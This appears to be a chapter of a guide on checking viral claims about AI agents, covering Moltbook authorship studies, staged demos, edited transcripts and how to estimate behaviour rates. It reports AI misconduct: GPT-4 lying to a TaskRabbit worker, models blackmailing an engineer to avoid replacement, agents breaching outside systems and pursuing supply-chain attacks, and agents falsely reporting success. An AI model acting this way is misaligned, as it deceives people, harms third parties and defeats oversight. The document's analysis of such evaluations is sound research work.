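Zerhoudi and colleagues studied the same question with other data. They took the 100 most active agents that were still posting or commenting near the end of the 40 days they studied, and found that 99 had irregular timing. Yet the typical gap between one action and the next was under four minutes, and for many agents under one minute. The busiest account made 58,995 posts and comments with a median gap of about a hundredth of a second, which is faster than any human types. The comparison with Li isn't exact, because this study also counted comments and called anything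 from 0.7 upward irregular. It also selected the most active agents, which aren't typical. But it shows that irregular timing is compatible with full automation.

Regular timing doesn't show that an agent chose its own subject. An owner can write "praise our token in every post" into SOUL.md, and the heartbeat will then trigger those posts on schedule. Li acknowledges that an operator could have an agent post promotional material at regular intervals, or could occasionally prompt it to post something non-promotional. At best, the timing of a post is evidence of what triggered it. It can't distinguish a post that the configuration file invited from one that nothing invited, and most arguments about viral screenshots are about that distinction.

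Timing is much better evidence of scripts. Li found four accounts that had written 131,399 comments, nearly all of them on 5 February. That was almost a third of all the comments collected up to that date. When two of the four commented on the same post, the median gap between them was 12 seconds. *When Agents Talk* reports spam campaigns that peaked at about 5,000 posts in one minute. Independent agents on separate schedules would be very unlikely to produce either pattern, so by far the best explanation is a common script run by a person.

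### Did anything confirm the timing results?

Li acknowledges having no set of posts whose origin was already known. The study therefore looked for other signs that should accompany human influence: the content of the posts, such as promotional language, and features of the owner's X account, such as having no followers or an automatically generated name. In the version of 12 February, neither was significantly associated with timing. Li takes this to mean that the signs capture different dimensions of human involvement. That may be so, but the same result would be expected if irregular timing had little to do with human involvement.

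The same signs had seemed to agree in the version of 7 February, five days earlier. In that version, the share of owners with no followers rose from 18.3% among the most regular accounts to 28.5% among the most irregular, and Li presented the agreement as support for the method. The earlier version covered fewer posts and classified accounts with as few as three posts. It put 26.5% of classifiable accounts in the autonomous group and 36.8% in the human-influenced one. The later version's longer window and stricter rules raised the human-influenced share to over half. Threads started by autonomous accounts drew more comments in the earlier version but fewer in the later one.

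That left the shutdown as the main confirmation. Moltbook had reset every agent's credentials, and Li argues that people who prompted their agents by hand would have noticed and come back first. Of the accounts that posted in the first six hours after the restart, 87.7% had irregular timing, compared with 36.9% overall.

Elsewhere in the same paper, Li writes that agents on a heartbeat "required no manual reconfiguration" and resumed posting before people did, and uses this to explain why the autonomous share jumped to 47.9% between 3 and 6 February. The two explanations contradict each other, because if every agent needed new credentials, an agent on a heartbeat had to wait for its owner like any other. The two percentages can both be right, since one covers six hours and the other three days.

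The comparison has other problems. The 87.7% and the 36.9% appear in both versions with an identical test statistic, although the rule for classifying accounts changed between them and the later version's overall figure is 54.8%. Li seems to have carried the old result over without recalculating it. Also, an account that posted before the shutdown and again within six hours of the restart has a gap of nearly two days between posts, which by itself raises the coefficient. If Li left those gaps in, they produced part of the 87.7%, and that part is weak evidence of human involvement.

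Li discloses that the work took under three weeks, relied heavily on AI tools and may still contain errors, and has published the code and derived data so that others can check it. Li makes a good case that much of the posting on Moltbook didn't follow a regular schedule. But the study doesn't show that a person wrote any particular viral post, and it shouldn't be cited as if it did.

### Other attempts to settle the question

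Nobody seems to have repeated Li's classification on separate data, and most later work on Moltbook avoids the question of who wrote the posts. *When Agents Talk* says its findings don't depend on the answer, since a malicious instruction can do the same damage whoever posted it. *Frame Entrepreneurs in an AI Agent Community* (2026) did not check whether the accounts it studied were non-human, and limits its conclusions to agent-like text. Jose, Nair and Greenstadt (2026), in *Large-Scale Analysis of Persuasive Content on Moltbook*, warn that some of the content may come from humans imitating agents. The Network Contagion Research Institute, which Li cites as the opposing view, examined about 47,000 posts from the first three days and judged authorship "fundamentally ambiguous".

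A better test of the timing method would use agents whose instructions are known. Researchers could run some agents purely on a schedule, prompt others by hand, and see whether the method sorts them correctly. Li suggests a similar experiment. Wilson and colleagues' agents would supply the scheduled group, since their configuration files and schedules are on record, although that study examined what the agents wrote, not the intervals between their posts.

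### Staged demonstrations

Videos also raise questions about origin, which can be easier to answer because the people who made them are often happy to explain. In February 2025, a clip spread of two voice agents on a call about a hotel booking. Once each learned that the other was an AI, they switched from English to rapid chirps. Many viewers thought the agents had started using a private language on their own.

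Two developers, Boris Starkov and Anton Pidkuiko, had built the demonstration at a hackathon and called it Gibberlink. They had set the agents up to switch to sound signals when they recognized another AI. The chirps came from ggwave, an existing open-source program that encodes text as sound, so anyone with the program could decode them. The agents did make the switch during the call, but the idea came from the developers, so in the terms used above, the configuration invited the behavior.

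A video posted to the YouTube channel Graham Dot Zip on 12 October 2026 is harder to classify. According to the caption, a company had sent an AI recruiter to interview the creator, so he had sent an AI to represent him. In the video, his assistant, Victor, exaggerated his work experience and offered to accept a salary of $60,000, over his objections. The two AIs then kept saying goodbye to each other. Other accounts reposted the video as real. The scene was plausible, since 63% of 2,950 job candidates surveyed by the hiring platform Greenhouse said that an AI had interviewed them.

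Lead Stories' *Video Of AI Recruiter Job Interview With AI Agent Representing Applicant* (2026) rated the video "NOT real" after a Lead Stories editor wrote to the creator to ask about it. The creator confirmed that it was a parody and that he wasn't taking part in real interviews. But he said the conversations were improvised and that he didn't prompt the AIs to deliver scripted lines, "so they're staged but not scripted".

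If he is right, the job interview was fake but the AIs' words were genuine. People who shared the video as proof that a company had conducted this interview were wrong. The video may still show that an AI assistant can inflate a résumé, though a person set up the scene with comedy in mind. It is unclear from what he told Lead Stories how he had described Victor's job to the assistant beforehand, or how many conversations he recorded before he got a funny one.

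## Finding what the excerpt leaves out

An accurate transcript can still mislead, because somebody chose where it starts and stops. The excerpt may omit the instruction that explains a strange reply, or the ending in which the agent fails or retracts what it said. An editor may also join several conversations so that they read as one.

In an invented example, a screenshot from a small theater's office goes viral. In it, an employee asks the office's AI agent whether Dana, the manager, knows about the files. The agent replies, "No, and she mustn't. She would shut it down. I've moved them where she won't look." The caption is "AI agent hides files from its boss to avoid shutdown".

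The full log starts ten minutes before the screenshot. The employee had told the agent that Dana was turning fifty on Friday, that she hated parties and would cancel any she heard about, and that the guest list and the cake order had to come out of the shared folder. "It" referred to the party. The log also continues after the screenshot. The attempt to move the files had returned an error, and two minutes later the agent wrote: "I was wrong. The files are still in the shared folder."

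So a person had asked for the secrecy, and no file had moved. The log does show that the agent reported success without checking, which is a fault, but a less dramatic one than the caption claimed.

That fault is common enough to matter when an excerpt ends with the agent saying it has done something. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) examined 9,876 runs in which agents handled simulated customer-service requests, such as flight changes and refunds. Of these, 1,730 failed, and 36% of the failures (about 6% of all runs) ended in "false success", with the agent closing as if it had done the job. The share of failures that ended this way ranged from 3% in telecom to 47% in retail.

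### What to ask for

A checker who has reached the agent's owner can ask for:

- the standing instructions, and any stored notes that the software added to the model's input;
- everything before the first line of the excerpt, back to the start of the session;
- everything after the last line, to the end of the run, and any later correction by the agent;
- the time of each message, which exposes joined sessions and reordered passages;
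- the original wording of any question that somebody edited, and any replies that the user regenerated;
- the tool calls and their results, to compare with what the agent reported;
- every point at which a person gave a hint, did a step by hand or replaced the model's text;
- a list of what the owner removed for privacy.

An owner who won't publish a log full of private mail may still let a journalist read it. In July 2026, METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI models can do, outlined the questions that outside investigators of serious incidents should answer and the access they might need.

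Three older stories show what such requests can reveal. In each, the people who made the excerpt disclosed a lot about how they made it, though often not where most readers would look.

### The Guardian's GPT-3 essay

On 8 September 2020 the Guardian published an essay headlined "A robot wrote this entire article. Are you scared yet, human?" The "robot" was GPT-3, a language model from OpenAI. Readers shared the essay more than 46,000 times, according to *Guardian opinion editor was 'blown away' by AI-written comment piece* (Tobitt, 2020).

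The essay was reassuring because its prompt asked for about 500 words on "why humans have nothing to fear from AI" and supplied an introduction that included the line "Artificial Intelligence will not destroy humans. Believe me." Liam Porr, a computer science student, generated eight essays because the quality of GPT-3's output varied. Amana Fontanella-Khan, the editor who had commissioned the piece, then combined the parts she found most thought-provoking.

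In a note below the GPT-3 essay, the Guardian said its editors had picked "the best parts of each" output, cut lines and paragraphs, and changed the order in places. It said this took less time than editing many human op-eds. Mind Matters' *Did GPT-3 Really Write That Guardian Essay Without Human Help?* (2020) quotes the note.

The newspaper didn't publish the eight originals or mark the cuts, as The Next Web's *The Guardian's GPT-3-generated article is everything wrong with AI media hype* (2020) pointed out. That was a serious omission, because the essay was impressive for holding together as an argument. Without the originals, nobody outside the newspaper could tell whether GPT-3 had written eight decent essays or a few good paragraphs scattered through eight poor ones. The Next Web suspected that the editors had cut a lot of incomprehensible text, but it hadn't seen the originals either.

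Fontanella-Khan told Tobitt that running all eight "would have seemed like just too much". That is a fair reason not to print them all in a newspaper, but a link to them would have needed only one line. She also considered the piece representative of what GPT-3's best outputs could be, which is a much more modest claim than the headline's.

### Blake Lemoine's interview with LaMDA

In June 2022 Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer, published an "interview" in which LaMDA, the company's conversational language model, described its feelings and its fear of being turned off. He thought LaMDA might be sentient. His internal memo, *Is LaMDA Sentient?* (Lemoine, 2022), explains at the end how he and a collaborator put the interview together.

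Lemoine and his collaborator drew on nine conversations with LaMDA, four that Lemoine held on 28 March and five that the collaborator held two days later. They shortened the material to make it enjoyable to read in one sitting, and sometimes changed the order of the exchanges. Where they had typed "continue" to get more text, they sometimes joined the replies into one. They also reworded some of their own questions, which they marked "[edited]", but kept LaMDA's wording. Their memo linked to the raw transcripts and gave the hours of the conversations, so that colleagues with access to Google's logs could check the edited version.

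The public version opens with a much shorter note, in which Lemoine says that there were several sessions because of "technical limitations" and that he edited prompts but never responses. The note omits the number of conversations, the reordering and the joined replies. These details still reached the press, because the Washington Post's story included the memo and Business Insider's *The transcript used as evidence that a Google AI was sentient* reported them.

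The editing affects some of the most striking lines. LaMDA's statement "I want everyone to understand that I am, in fact, a person" answers a question in which Lemoine assumed that it wanted people to know it was sentient. He marked that question as edited, so a reader can't see what he originally asked. The Washington Post quoted "I think I am human at my core", which LaMDA said straight after the collaborator remarked, "Ah, that sounds so human." Lemoine also asks how LaMDA's inner experience has changed during "this conversation", but the document combines nine conversations, so it is unclear which exchanges the answer covers.

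The biggest loss may be the variation between conversations. Lemoine himself points out in the memo that LaMDA generated different personas, whose properties could vary from one conversation to the next. Joining nine conversations hides that variation and gives the impression of a single speaker with settled views. The raw transcripts might show whether LaMDA answered the same questions differently on another day, or to somebody who expected it to deny having feelings, though they couldn't show whether it was sentient.

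### GPT-4 and the TaskRabbit worker

The third story appeared in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit, had tested whether early versions of GPT-4 could copy themselves and acquire resources. The report gives an example in five short bullet points. The model messages a worker on TaskRabbit, a site for hiring people for odd jobs, and asks for help with a CAPTCHA, a puzzle websites use to keep out software. The worker asks, half joking, whether he is talking to a robot. The model reasons that it should hide that it is a robot and make up an excuse, and then claims to have a vision impairment. The worker provides the solution in the last bullet point.

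Retellings often left out two facts that the report disclosed. Just before and after the example, the report said that the models were ineffective at replicating on their own. In a footnote six subsections earlier, it called the examples throughout the document "cherry picked".

ARC's evaluation team later published much of the run's transcript in ARC Evals' *The TaskRabbit example*, with different colors for text by the model and text by people. It shows how much the researchers supplied:

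- The opening prompt told the model that it couldn't solve CAPTCHAs, and set it the task of hiring a human to open an account with a CAPTCHA-solving service.
- The prompt provided a TaskRabbit account, an email address, a debit card with a $250 balance and the false name Mary Brown.
- The model had no working browser, so a researcher carried out its typing and clicking by hand and was "fairly forgiving" when a command was unclear.
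- When a second CAPTCHA blocked the login, the model planned to delegate it to a copy of itself. The researcher deleted that step and wrote a new one, pointing out that the worker could solve CAPTCHAs.

The worker had therefore already opened the account and solved one CAPTCHA before he asked his question. The bullet points also leave out the ending. The model gave him five stars and a 10% tip before it went back to enter his last solution, and by then the CAPTCHA had timed out. The researcher stopped there because they didn't want to bother the worker again.

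The fuller record weakens the popular claim that an AI got stuck and thought of hiring a human, but it supports the claim that the AI lied. According to the transcript, the model itself reasoned about concealment and invented the impairment. But ARC Evals withheld the exact wording of the general prompt, so an outsider can't rule out that something in it, besides the false name, encouraged the model to pass as human.

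Some later retellings do mention the human help. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) describes "heavy human scaffolding" and notes that the researchers suggested hiring a worker. If anything, this understates their role, since hiring a worker was the assigned task. The paper also concludes that the incident proved a competency for social manipulation, but one lie to one worker, who may not have cared much about the answer, is weak evidence for that.

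### What agents upvoted and what people shared

A selection misleads much less when its author labels it. In *Best Of Moltbook*, Scott Alexander introduces the posts as "my favorite Moltbook posts" and links each picture to its original. He also describes the posts that the agents themselves had upvoted most at the time. The top one was an account of a "workmanlike coding task", which other agents called "Brilliant" and "solid work". The runner-up was a complaint in Chinese about context compression, in which an agent shortens its record of earlier work to stay within its memory limits. The agent that posted it said it was embarrassed at forgetting things and had even registered a second Moltbook account after forgetting the first.

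Neither post resembles the viral themes that Li traced, such as claims of consciousness and anti-human manifestos. The posts that were popular with agents partly overlapped with those that were popular with the public. *How do AI agents talk about science and research?* (2026), which covered a small set of science-related posts, found that those about the agents' own memory and architecture drew more comments than those about human culture. But the popular group also included posts on identity and consciousness. People on X seem to have left out mainly the agents' technical discussions.

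This comparison is rough because nobody seems to have matched upvotes with human shares post by post. Upvotes are also a poor guide to what agents find interesting, since some agents voted automatically.

English-speaking visitors were also unlikely to capture posts they couldn't read. *Let There Be Claws* (2026) found that the largest topic among early posts consisted of Chinese-language posts about AI agents and identity. Many other posts were bland. *The Rise of AI Agent Communities* (2026) rated 64.65% of posts as neutral in tone, and *The Moltbook Files* (2026) lists error reports and tool failures as one of its more than 60 topics.

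### The email to Rob Pike

On 25 December 2025 Rob Pike, a co-creator of the programming language Go, received an email that thanked him warmly for his life's work and was signed "Claude Opus 4.5". He posted it on Bluesky with a furious reply. Some people who saw it were outraged that Anthropic, Claude's maker, would send such emails.

In this case a complete record was available. In *How Rob Pike got spammed with an AI slop "act of kindness"*, Willison (2025) traced the email to AI Village, an experiment by the nonprofit Sage in which agents pursue open-ended goals and anyone can replay what they did. He couldn't easily find the episode in the replay viewer, so he downloaded the data behind the page and had an AI coding tool extract every entry about Pike.

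The entries begin at 18:37 UTC, when the agent reported that it had found Pike's address by adding ".patch" to the web address of a code change on GitHub. It typed the subject line in one session and the body in another, and at 18:43 it reported that it had sent the email. Pike's copy is timestamped 5:43 a.m., which matches the log on a clock eleven hours ahead of UTC, as in Sydney in December.

The log confirmed that an AI had composed and sent the email, but it also changed who seemed responsible. Anthropic had no part in running the experiment. The organizers had given the agents email accounts and the goal "Do random acts of kindness", and the agent chose to write to famous programmers. Pike was the third it emailed that morning, after Anders Hejlsberg and Guido van Rossum. Willison blamed the people who let agents email strangers without human review.

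### What outsiders can check in AI Village

AI Village has run since April 2025, and its organizers have opened nearly all of its data to researchers who apply for access. AI Digest's *AI Village dataset* contains about 1.14 million steps of computer use with screenshots, 123,000 chat messages and 165,000 notes that agents wrote for their own memory. Researchers can use it to see what came before and after a viral clip, and to compare an agent's account of an action with the screenshots.

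The documentation recommends that comparison because agents "mis-see, misunderstand, or misreport" what happened. In a harmless example from the Pike log, the agent headed its progress report "Day 268", although it was day 265 by the site's count.

Outsiders can also check whether people steered the agents. Binksmith writes in *How the AI Village works* that the staff usually send the agents a goal at the start of the week and then between one and four further messages, all visible in the group chat. From April to August 2025, any viewer could write in that chat, and some sent the agents on odd errands or trolled them. A strange clip from that summer may therefore show an agent responding to a viewer's suggestion a few lines earlier. The Pike email also predates the current rule that agents need staff approval before they contact strangers.

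AI Digest leaves the exact prompts out of the public record, though it may release them separately to vetted researchers, and it hasn't published the code that runs the agents. It provides a dated list of changes to both so that researchers don't mistake the effect of a new instruction for a change in the agents' own tendencies. It has also removed passwords and hidden some screenshots that contained personal information.

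Few outsiders seem to have published checks so far. Besides Willison, Christine Kozobarich and Ophira Horwitz wrote a guest post on AI Digest's *Village blog* about the behavior of two Gemini models. The project's own staff have found some of the least flattering results. Willison cites their report that Claude agents sent about 300 emails to charities and game journalists within two weeks. Most of the emails contained errors or invented details, and most of the addresses were made up.

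### Why people still need excerpts

Hardly anyone will read a full log. At ten seconds per step, reading the computer-use records in the AI Village dataset would take a person more than 3,000 hours. Binksmith admits that the team can report only a fraction of what happens and doesn't notice much of the rest. If people could discuss only logs they had read in full, most of what agents do would go unreported, including the failures that the public has most reason to know about.

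Summaries by a language model can help with this, but they also need checking. It's FOSS's *F\*\*\* You! Co-Creator of Go Language is Rightly Furious* quotes AI Village's account that agents in the Christmas project sent "hundreds of unsolicited emails to famous programmers". The village's public timeline consists of summaries that AI Digest labels as written by a Claude model and possibly inaccurate. If the quotation came from the timeline, "hundreds" needs checking against the agents' sent mail.

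The other reason to cut a log is to protect the privacy of its owner and of anyone else whose words it contains. Some of those people may never have agreed to take part, like the TaskRabbit worker, whose name ARC Evals removed. For coding sessions, which are often less personal, Willison has released a tool that turns a complete Claude Code transcript into web pages that anyone can share.

A short excerpt can be fair if it includes the instruction that led to the quoted words, marks its cuts, gives the outcome and, where privacy allows, tells readers how to get the rest. Willison's post on the Pike email comes close. It quotes four log entries with their times, states the goal the organizers had set, blacks out the email addresses and gives the command he used to download everything else.

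## Estimating how often the behavior happens

A screenshot that has passed every check so far shows what happened in one run. Captions usually make a broader claim, such as "AI agents are plotting" or "AI agents lie to their owners". How well one genuine case supports such a claim depends mostly on how many outputs people could choose from.

### The chance of at least one case

Let p be the chance that any one output shows the behavior, and N the number of outputs. The chance that a given output doesn't show it is 1 − p. If the outputs are independent, meaning that what happens in one doesn't change the odds in another, the chance that none of them shows it is 1 − p multiplied by itself N times, or (1 − p)^N. Otherwise there is at least one case, so:

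chance of at least one case = 1 − (1 − p)^N

Li's timing study covered 226,938 Moltbook posts. If one post in 100,000 shows some alarming behavior, the expected number of cases is 226,938 × 0.00001, or about 2.3. The chance of at least one is 1 − 0.99999^226,938, or about 90%. Other rates give these results:

| Rate of the behavior | Expected cases in 226,938 posts | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
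| 1 in 100 | 2,269 | Practically 100% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 23 | Practically 100% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 2.3 | 90% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.23 | 20% |
| 1 in 10,000,000 | 0.02 | 2% |

An agent that posted once a day and misbehaved once in 100,000 posts would take about 270 years, on average, to produce a case. At the same rate per post, Moltbook would probably have produced one within the fourteen days that Li studied.

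Posts on Moltbook aren't fully independent, since agents pick up themes from one another and one owner's script can fill the site with near-copies. The expected number of cases is still 2.3, but bunching makes it more likely that there are none. If cases always came in bursts of ten, the site would see 0.23 bursts on average, and the chance of at least one case would drop from 90% to about 20%. Bunching also means that ten screenshots from the same burst provide little more evidence than one.

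### Why one screenshot reveals so little about the rate

Imagine a reader who has no idea whether agents write such posts once in 100 outputs or once in 100,000, and who gives each rate a 50% chance. Then a genuine screenshot turns up. If the higher rate is right, Li's posts were practically certain to include a case. If the lower one is right, the chance was still 90%. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence, weights each possibility by how probable it made the evidence. The reader's new confidence in the higher rate is therefore:

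(0.5 × 1.00) / (0.5 × 1.00 + 0.5 × 0.90) ≈ 0.53

The two rates differ by a factor of a thousand, yet the screenshot moves the reader only from 50% to 53%.

The same post would be strong evidence if the reader had picked it at random from Li's collection. The chance of drawing a post that shows the behavior is 1% under the higher rate and 0.001% under the lower one, so she should then favor the higher rate by 1,000 to 1. The difference is that a crowd of people looking for something to share will usually find rare posts that a random draw would usually miss.

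The 53% figure assumes that the crowd is thorough. If people spot and share only one case in ten, the chance of any screenshot appearing at the lower rate would be 20%, and seeing one should raise the reader's confidence in the higher rate to about 83%. The effect is the same if cases come in bursts of ten. So many people were combing through Moltbook in its first weeks that they probably missed few of the most striking posts. One alarming post is stronger evidence for the higher rate on a platform that hardly anyone watches.

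A genuine screenshot is also decent evidence against extremely low rates. If the rate were one in 10 million, there would have been only a 2% chance of any case among Li's posts. A reader who initially considered that rate and one in 100 equally likely should end up about 98% sure of the higher one. But the screenshot does very little to distinguish a behavior that happens often from one that happens once in a hundred thousand times.

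### The runs that nobody posts

One person can also produce a large N by running the same prompt repeatedly. If a chatbot gives a sinister reply 5% of the time, someone who generates 20 replies has a 64% chance of getting at least one (1 − 0.95^20). If he posts only that one, readers don't see the other 19. This survivorship bias can occur without any dishonesty. If a thousand people each try the prompt once, about 50 will get the sinister reply and have something to post, and the other 950 will forget about it.

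The way to estimate how often a behavior happens is to run the agent many times from the same starting point, with the same instructions, tools and model version, and to report every run. It's best to decide beforehand how many runs to do and what will count as a case, because otherwise it is tempting to stop after a striking example. Providers update their models, so a test in June may not use the version that produced a screenshot in January.

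When all the runs are uneventful, a shortcut called the rule of three shows how high the rate could still be. With no cases in n runs, the upper limit is about 3/n, at the usual 95% level of confidence. It follows from the formula for no cases, (1 − p)^n. The limit is the rate at which an empty result would have only a 5% chance:

1. Set (1 − p)^n = 0.05.
2. Take natural logarithms: n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3.
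3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so n × p ≈ 3 and p ≈ 3/n.

After 30 uneventful runs, the true rate could therefore still be as high as about 10%, and after 300, about 1%. Three dull answers to a viral prompt are weak grounds for calling the screenshot a fake. The shortcut is too rough for so few runs, but the exact calculation gives an upper limit of 63%.

### How often the situation arises

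Repeated runs show how often an agent does something once it is in a particular situation. They don't show how often agents get into that situation, which is a second denominator. A rate for ordinary use needs both:

rate in ordinary use = share of uses in which the situation arises × rate within the situation

Reports about blackmail by AI often left out the first factor. Anthropic's May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4, which describes the model's safety tests, includes one in which the model worked as an assistant at an invented company. It could read emails implying that the company was about to replace it and that the engineer responsible was having an affair. Its instructions were to consider the long-term consequences of its actions for its goals. Even when the emails described the replacement as more capable and sharing the model's values, the model tried to blackmail the engineer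 in 84% of runs.

The system card also explained that Anthropic had deliberately left the model no other way to improve its chances of survival. When the model had more options, it strongly preferred ethical ones, such as emailing pleas to the people making the decision. So 84% is the share of runs in which the model attempted blackmail, in a scenario Anthropic built to bring out that behavior. If such a situation came up once in 10 million real uses (an invented figure), an 84% rate would mean one blackmail attempt in about 12 million uses.

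Anthropic followed this up in June 2025 with *Agentic Misalignment*, which tested 16 models from several companies in similar scenarios. In one version, with 100 runs per model, Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash used blackmail in 96% of runs, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and xAI's Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) quotes Anthropic as saying that it knew of no such behavior in real deployments.

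In another version, Claude Opus 4 had to consider whether it was in a test. It blackmailed in 55% of the runs in which it concluded that the situation was real and in about 7% of those in which it concluded that it was a test. The model's own conclusion determined which group each run fell into, so the gap doesn't prove that the belief caused the difference. But it is a reason not to dismiss the blackmail as the model playing along with a test it had recognized. Contrived scenarios are also useful for finding behavior that ordinary use would take years to reveal, as long as the results aren't quoted as rates for ordinary use.

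The wording of a result can also obscure the first factor. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, reported that Anthropic's Mythos Preview "actively" continued sabotage in 7% of cases, compared with 4% for Sonnet 4.6, 3% for Opus 4.6 and none for Opus 4.7. The test measured whether a model would continue sabotage that was already under way. A headline such as "Mythos Preview sabotages 7% of its work" would omit that condition.

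### One set of incidents, several rates

The choice of denominator can greatly change the rate, even with a careful count of real cases. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to outside systems during tests. Anthropic found three by searching about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests in which it thought the model could have reached the internet. It found the fourth in a set of transcripts that the first search had missed.

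Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including many from training and from tests unrelated to cybersecurity. A first scan flagged 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and a Claude model reviewed those, finding the same four incidents and nothing else as bad. The rate is one in 47,000 for three incidents in 141,000 transcripts, one in 2.3 million for four in the 9.2 million flagged transcripts, and about one in 120 million for four in all 481 million.

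All three figures are correct, but most of the 481 million transcripts offered no opportunity for such an incident, so dividing by all of them makes the behavior look about 2,500 times rarer than it did in the first search. The figure based on 141,000 runs is the closest of the three to what a model does in a cybersecurity test with an open connection, although it may include many runs without an open connection. The number of incidents could also be too low, since the first search missed a case and the second relied partly on a model's judgment.

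The incidents may also be too different to count together. Ciaran Martin, the founding head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, told Scientific American that people had lumped together different failures at several organizations. OpenAI's agents found a way out of containment, Anthropic and Meta connected their tests to the internet by accident, and AISI allowed internet access on purpose. The incidents can be added up, but the total can't be turned into a rate because they didn't all happen in the same kind of situation.

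### Small changes in the setup

Because the situation matters so much, some researchers vary it deliberately. *Evaluating and Understanding Scheming Propensity in LLM Agents* (2026) gave agents realistic tasks that included chances to scheme, or covertly pursue goals against the wishes of the people in charge. For example, an agent might be able to protect itself from replacement or acquire resources. Agents hardly ever took these chances, even with strong incentives.

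The researchers could produce high rates by adding instructions designed to make agents more independent and goal-driven, but instructions taken from real agent products rarely had that effect. The high rates were also sensitive to small changes. In one case, removing a single tool cut the rate from 59% to 3%. Closer oversight sometimes raised the rate, although one would expect it to deter an agent.

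A jump from 3% to 59% is a serious problem for anyone generalizing from a screenshot. Two operators whose agents are identical except for one tool that no screenshot shows might honestly report opposite experiences. Similarly, a reassuring rate near zero might no longer hold after a small change.

*SchemeArena* (2026) also varies the conditions one at a time, and distinguishes whether agents scheme voluntarily from whether they can scheme when guided. Viral demonstrations often don't make this distinction. When someone coaches an agent through a deception and posts the result, the post usefully shows that the agent can deceive, but not that it is inclined to.

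### How AISI turned one alarming run into rates

In July 2026 AISI was running cybersecurity exercises in which an agent had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. AISI's *Incident Report* describes deliberately permissive conditions, with the internet open and some safety filters off, and discloses that some agents took sustained action against real people and organizations. In the worst run, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a software project unconnected to the exercise, and created fake accounts to pressure the project's developer into accepting the code. AISI (2026) later wrote that this caused no real-world harm.

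A reader could easily turn the incident into a misleading percentage. Red Sky Alliance, a security group, reports that AISI logged 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs, and repeats AISI's warning not to treat this count as a rate. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took such actions in nine of its 43 runs. Depending on which runs are counted, the figure could be 8% (runs by any model), 21% (runs by Mythos 5) or under 1% (the single worst run out of 122). None of these percentages shows what Mythos 5 would do in a different exercise, or whether it would attack again in the same one.

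AISI's follow-up study, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), investigated both questions. To see whether the attack would recur, the researchers replayed the worst run from just before a key step. Long runs exceed the amount of text a model can take in, so the software periodically replaces the earlier record with a summary. The researchers edited that summary, adding up to 16 clarifications that the developer was a real person outside the exercise and that the model was on the real internet. They then let the model continue for up to 50 turns. A simulator without internet access made up the responses to the model's commands, so nothing the model did could reach anyone.

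The researchers ran each of ten models 25 times at each of nine levels of clarification, for 225 runs per model. The original summary contained words such as "persona" and "sim", which wrongly suggested that real people were part of a simulation. The researchers replaced these with neutral wording for the replays, so the models started from a less misleading description than Mythos 5 had in July.

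Across the ten models, 42% of runs continued the attack, including runs in which the model only prepared for it. Mythos 5 continued in all 25 of its runs with 16 clarifications. The rule of three also applies when every run shows the behavior, so its true rate in that setup was probably at least 88%. When the researchers added a section headed DO NOT ATTACK, it still continued in 3 of 25 runs (12%), though with so few runs the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 4% to 30%. Opus 5.5, a later Anthropic model, never continued.

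The researchers also asked the models direct questions about the same situation. Once the summary included about four clarifications, Mythos 5 usually answered that attacking would harm a real person and was out of bounds, but it kept attacking just as often. So a screenshot of a chatbot promising never to hurt anyone is poor evidence of what the same model does in the middle of a long task. The gap between answer and action also depended on how the question was phrased. Most of the models tested attacked in situations where they said attacking would harm a real person, but only three showed a clear gap when the question was simply whether the developer was real.

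### Rates across a hundred scenarios

The replays all started from one incident. To find out how models behave in other exercises, AISI used 100 invented scenarios, each with a hard cybersecurity task, a defined target and a history of failed attempts. Järviniemi and colleagues counted how often each model reached the final stage of an attack, trying to deliver harmful code to somebody outside the exercise.

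| Model | Developer | Runs | Reached the final stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 500 | 60% |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 300 | 32% |
| Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 200 | 8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 500 | 7% |
| Opus 5 | Anthropic | 500 | 1% |
| Mythos 5.1 | Anthropic | 300 | 0.3% (one run) |
| Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 300 | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 500 | 0% |

By the rule of three, the two zeros are compatible with rates of up to 1% for Opus 5.5 and 0.6% for GPT-5.5. Those limits are a little too low. The 300 runs of Opus 5.5 are three runs of each of 100 scenarios, and runs of the same scenario tend to turn out alike. If they always did, there would be only 100 separate results, and the limit for Opus 5.5 would be 3%.

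An earlier report on the same test, *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2026), gave rates of 29% for GPT-6 Astra and 6% for GPT-5.6 Sol, compared with 32% and 7% in the later one. With a few hundred runs, chance alone could easily produce differences of that size.

The 60% for Mythos 5 is alarming, but it is the rate of attacks in AISI's test scenarios, not in the model's ordinary work. Souly and colleagues had a model write the scenarios and told it which kinds were likely to bring out the behavior. AISI also switched off the safeguards that normally block such activity. Anthropic judged Mythos 5 "roughly comparable" to Opus 4.8 in its own, broader tests of the model's behavior, while in AISI's scenarios the rates were 60% for Mythos 5 and 8% for Opus 4.8. Both findings could be right, because they come from different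 sets of situations.

### What moved the rates

Adding one sentence to the instructions greatly reduced how often GPT-6 Astra attacked. The scenarios normally listed what was in scope, and Souly and colleagues tried adding "Anything not listed as in scope is out of scope." Attacks fell from 26 of 50 runs to 4 of 49, so the clearer instructions did not eliminate the behavior. These runs came from the ten scenarios in which the model had misbehaved most in early testing, so the starting rate of 52% is higher than its usual rate.

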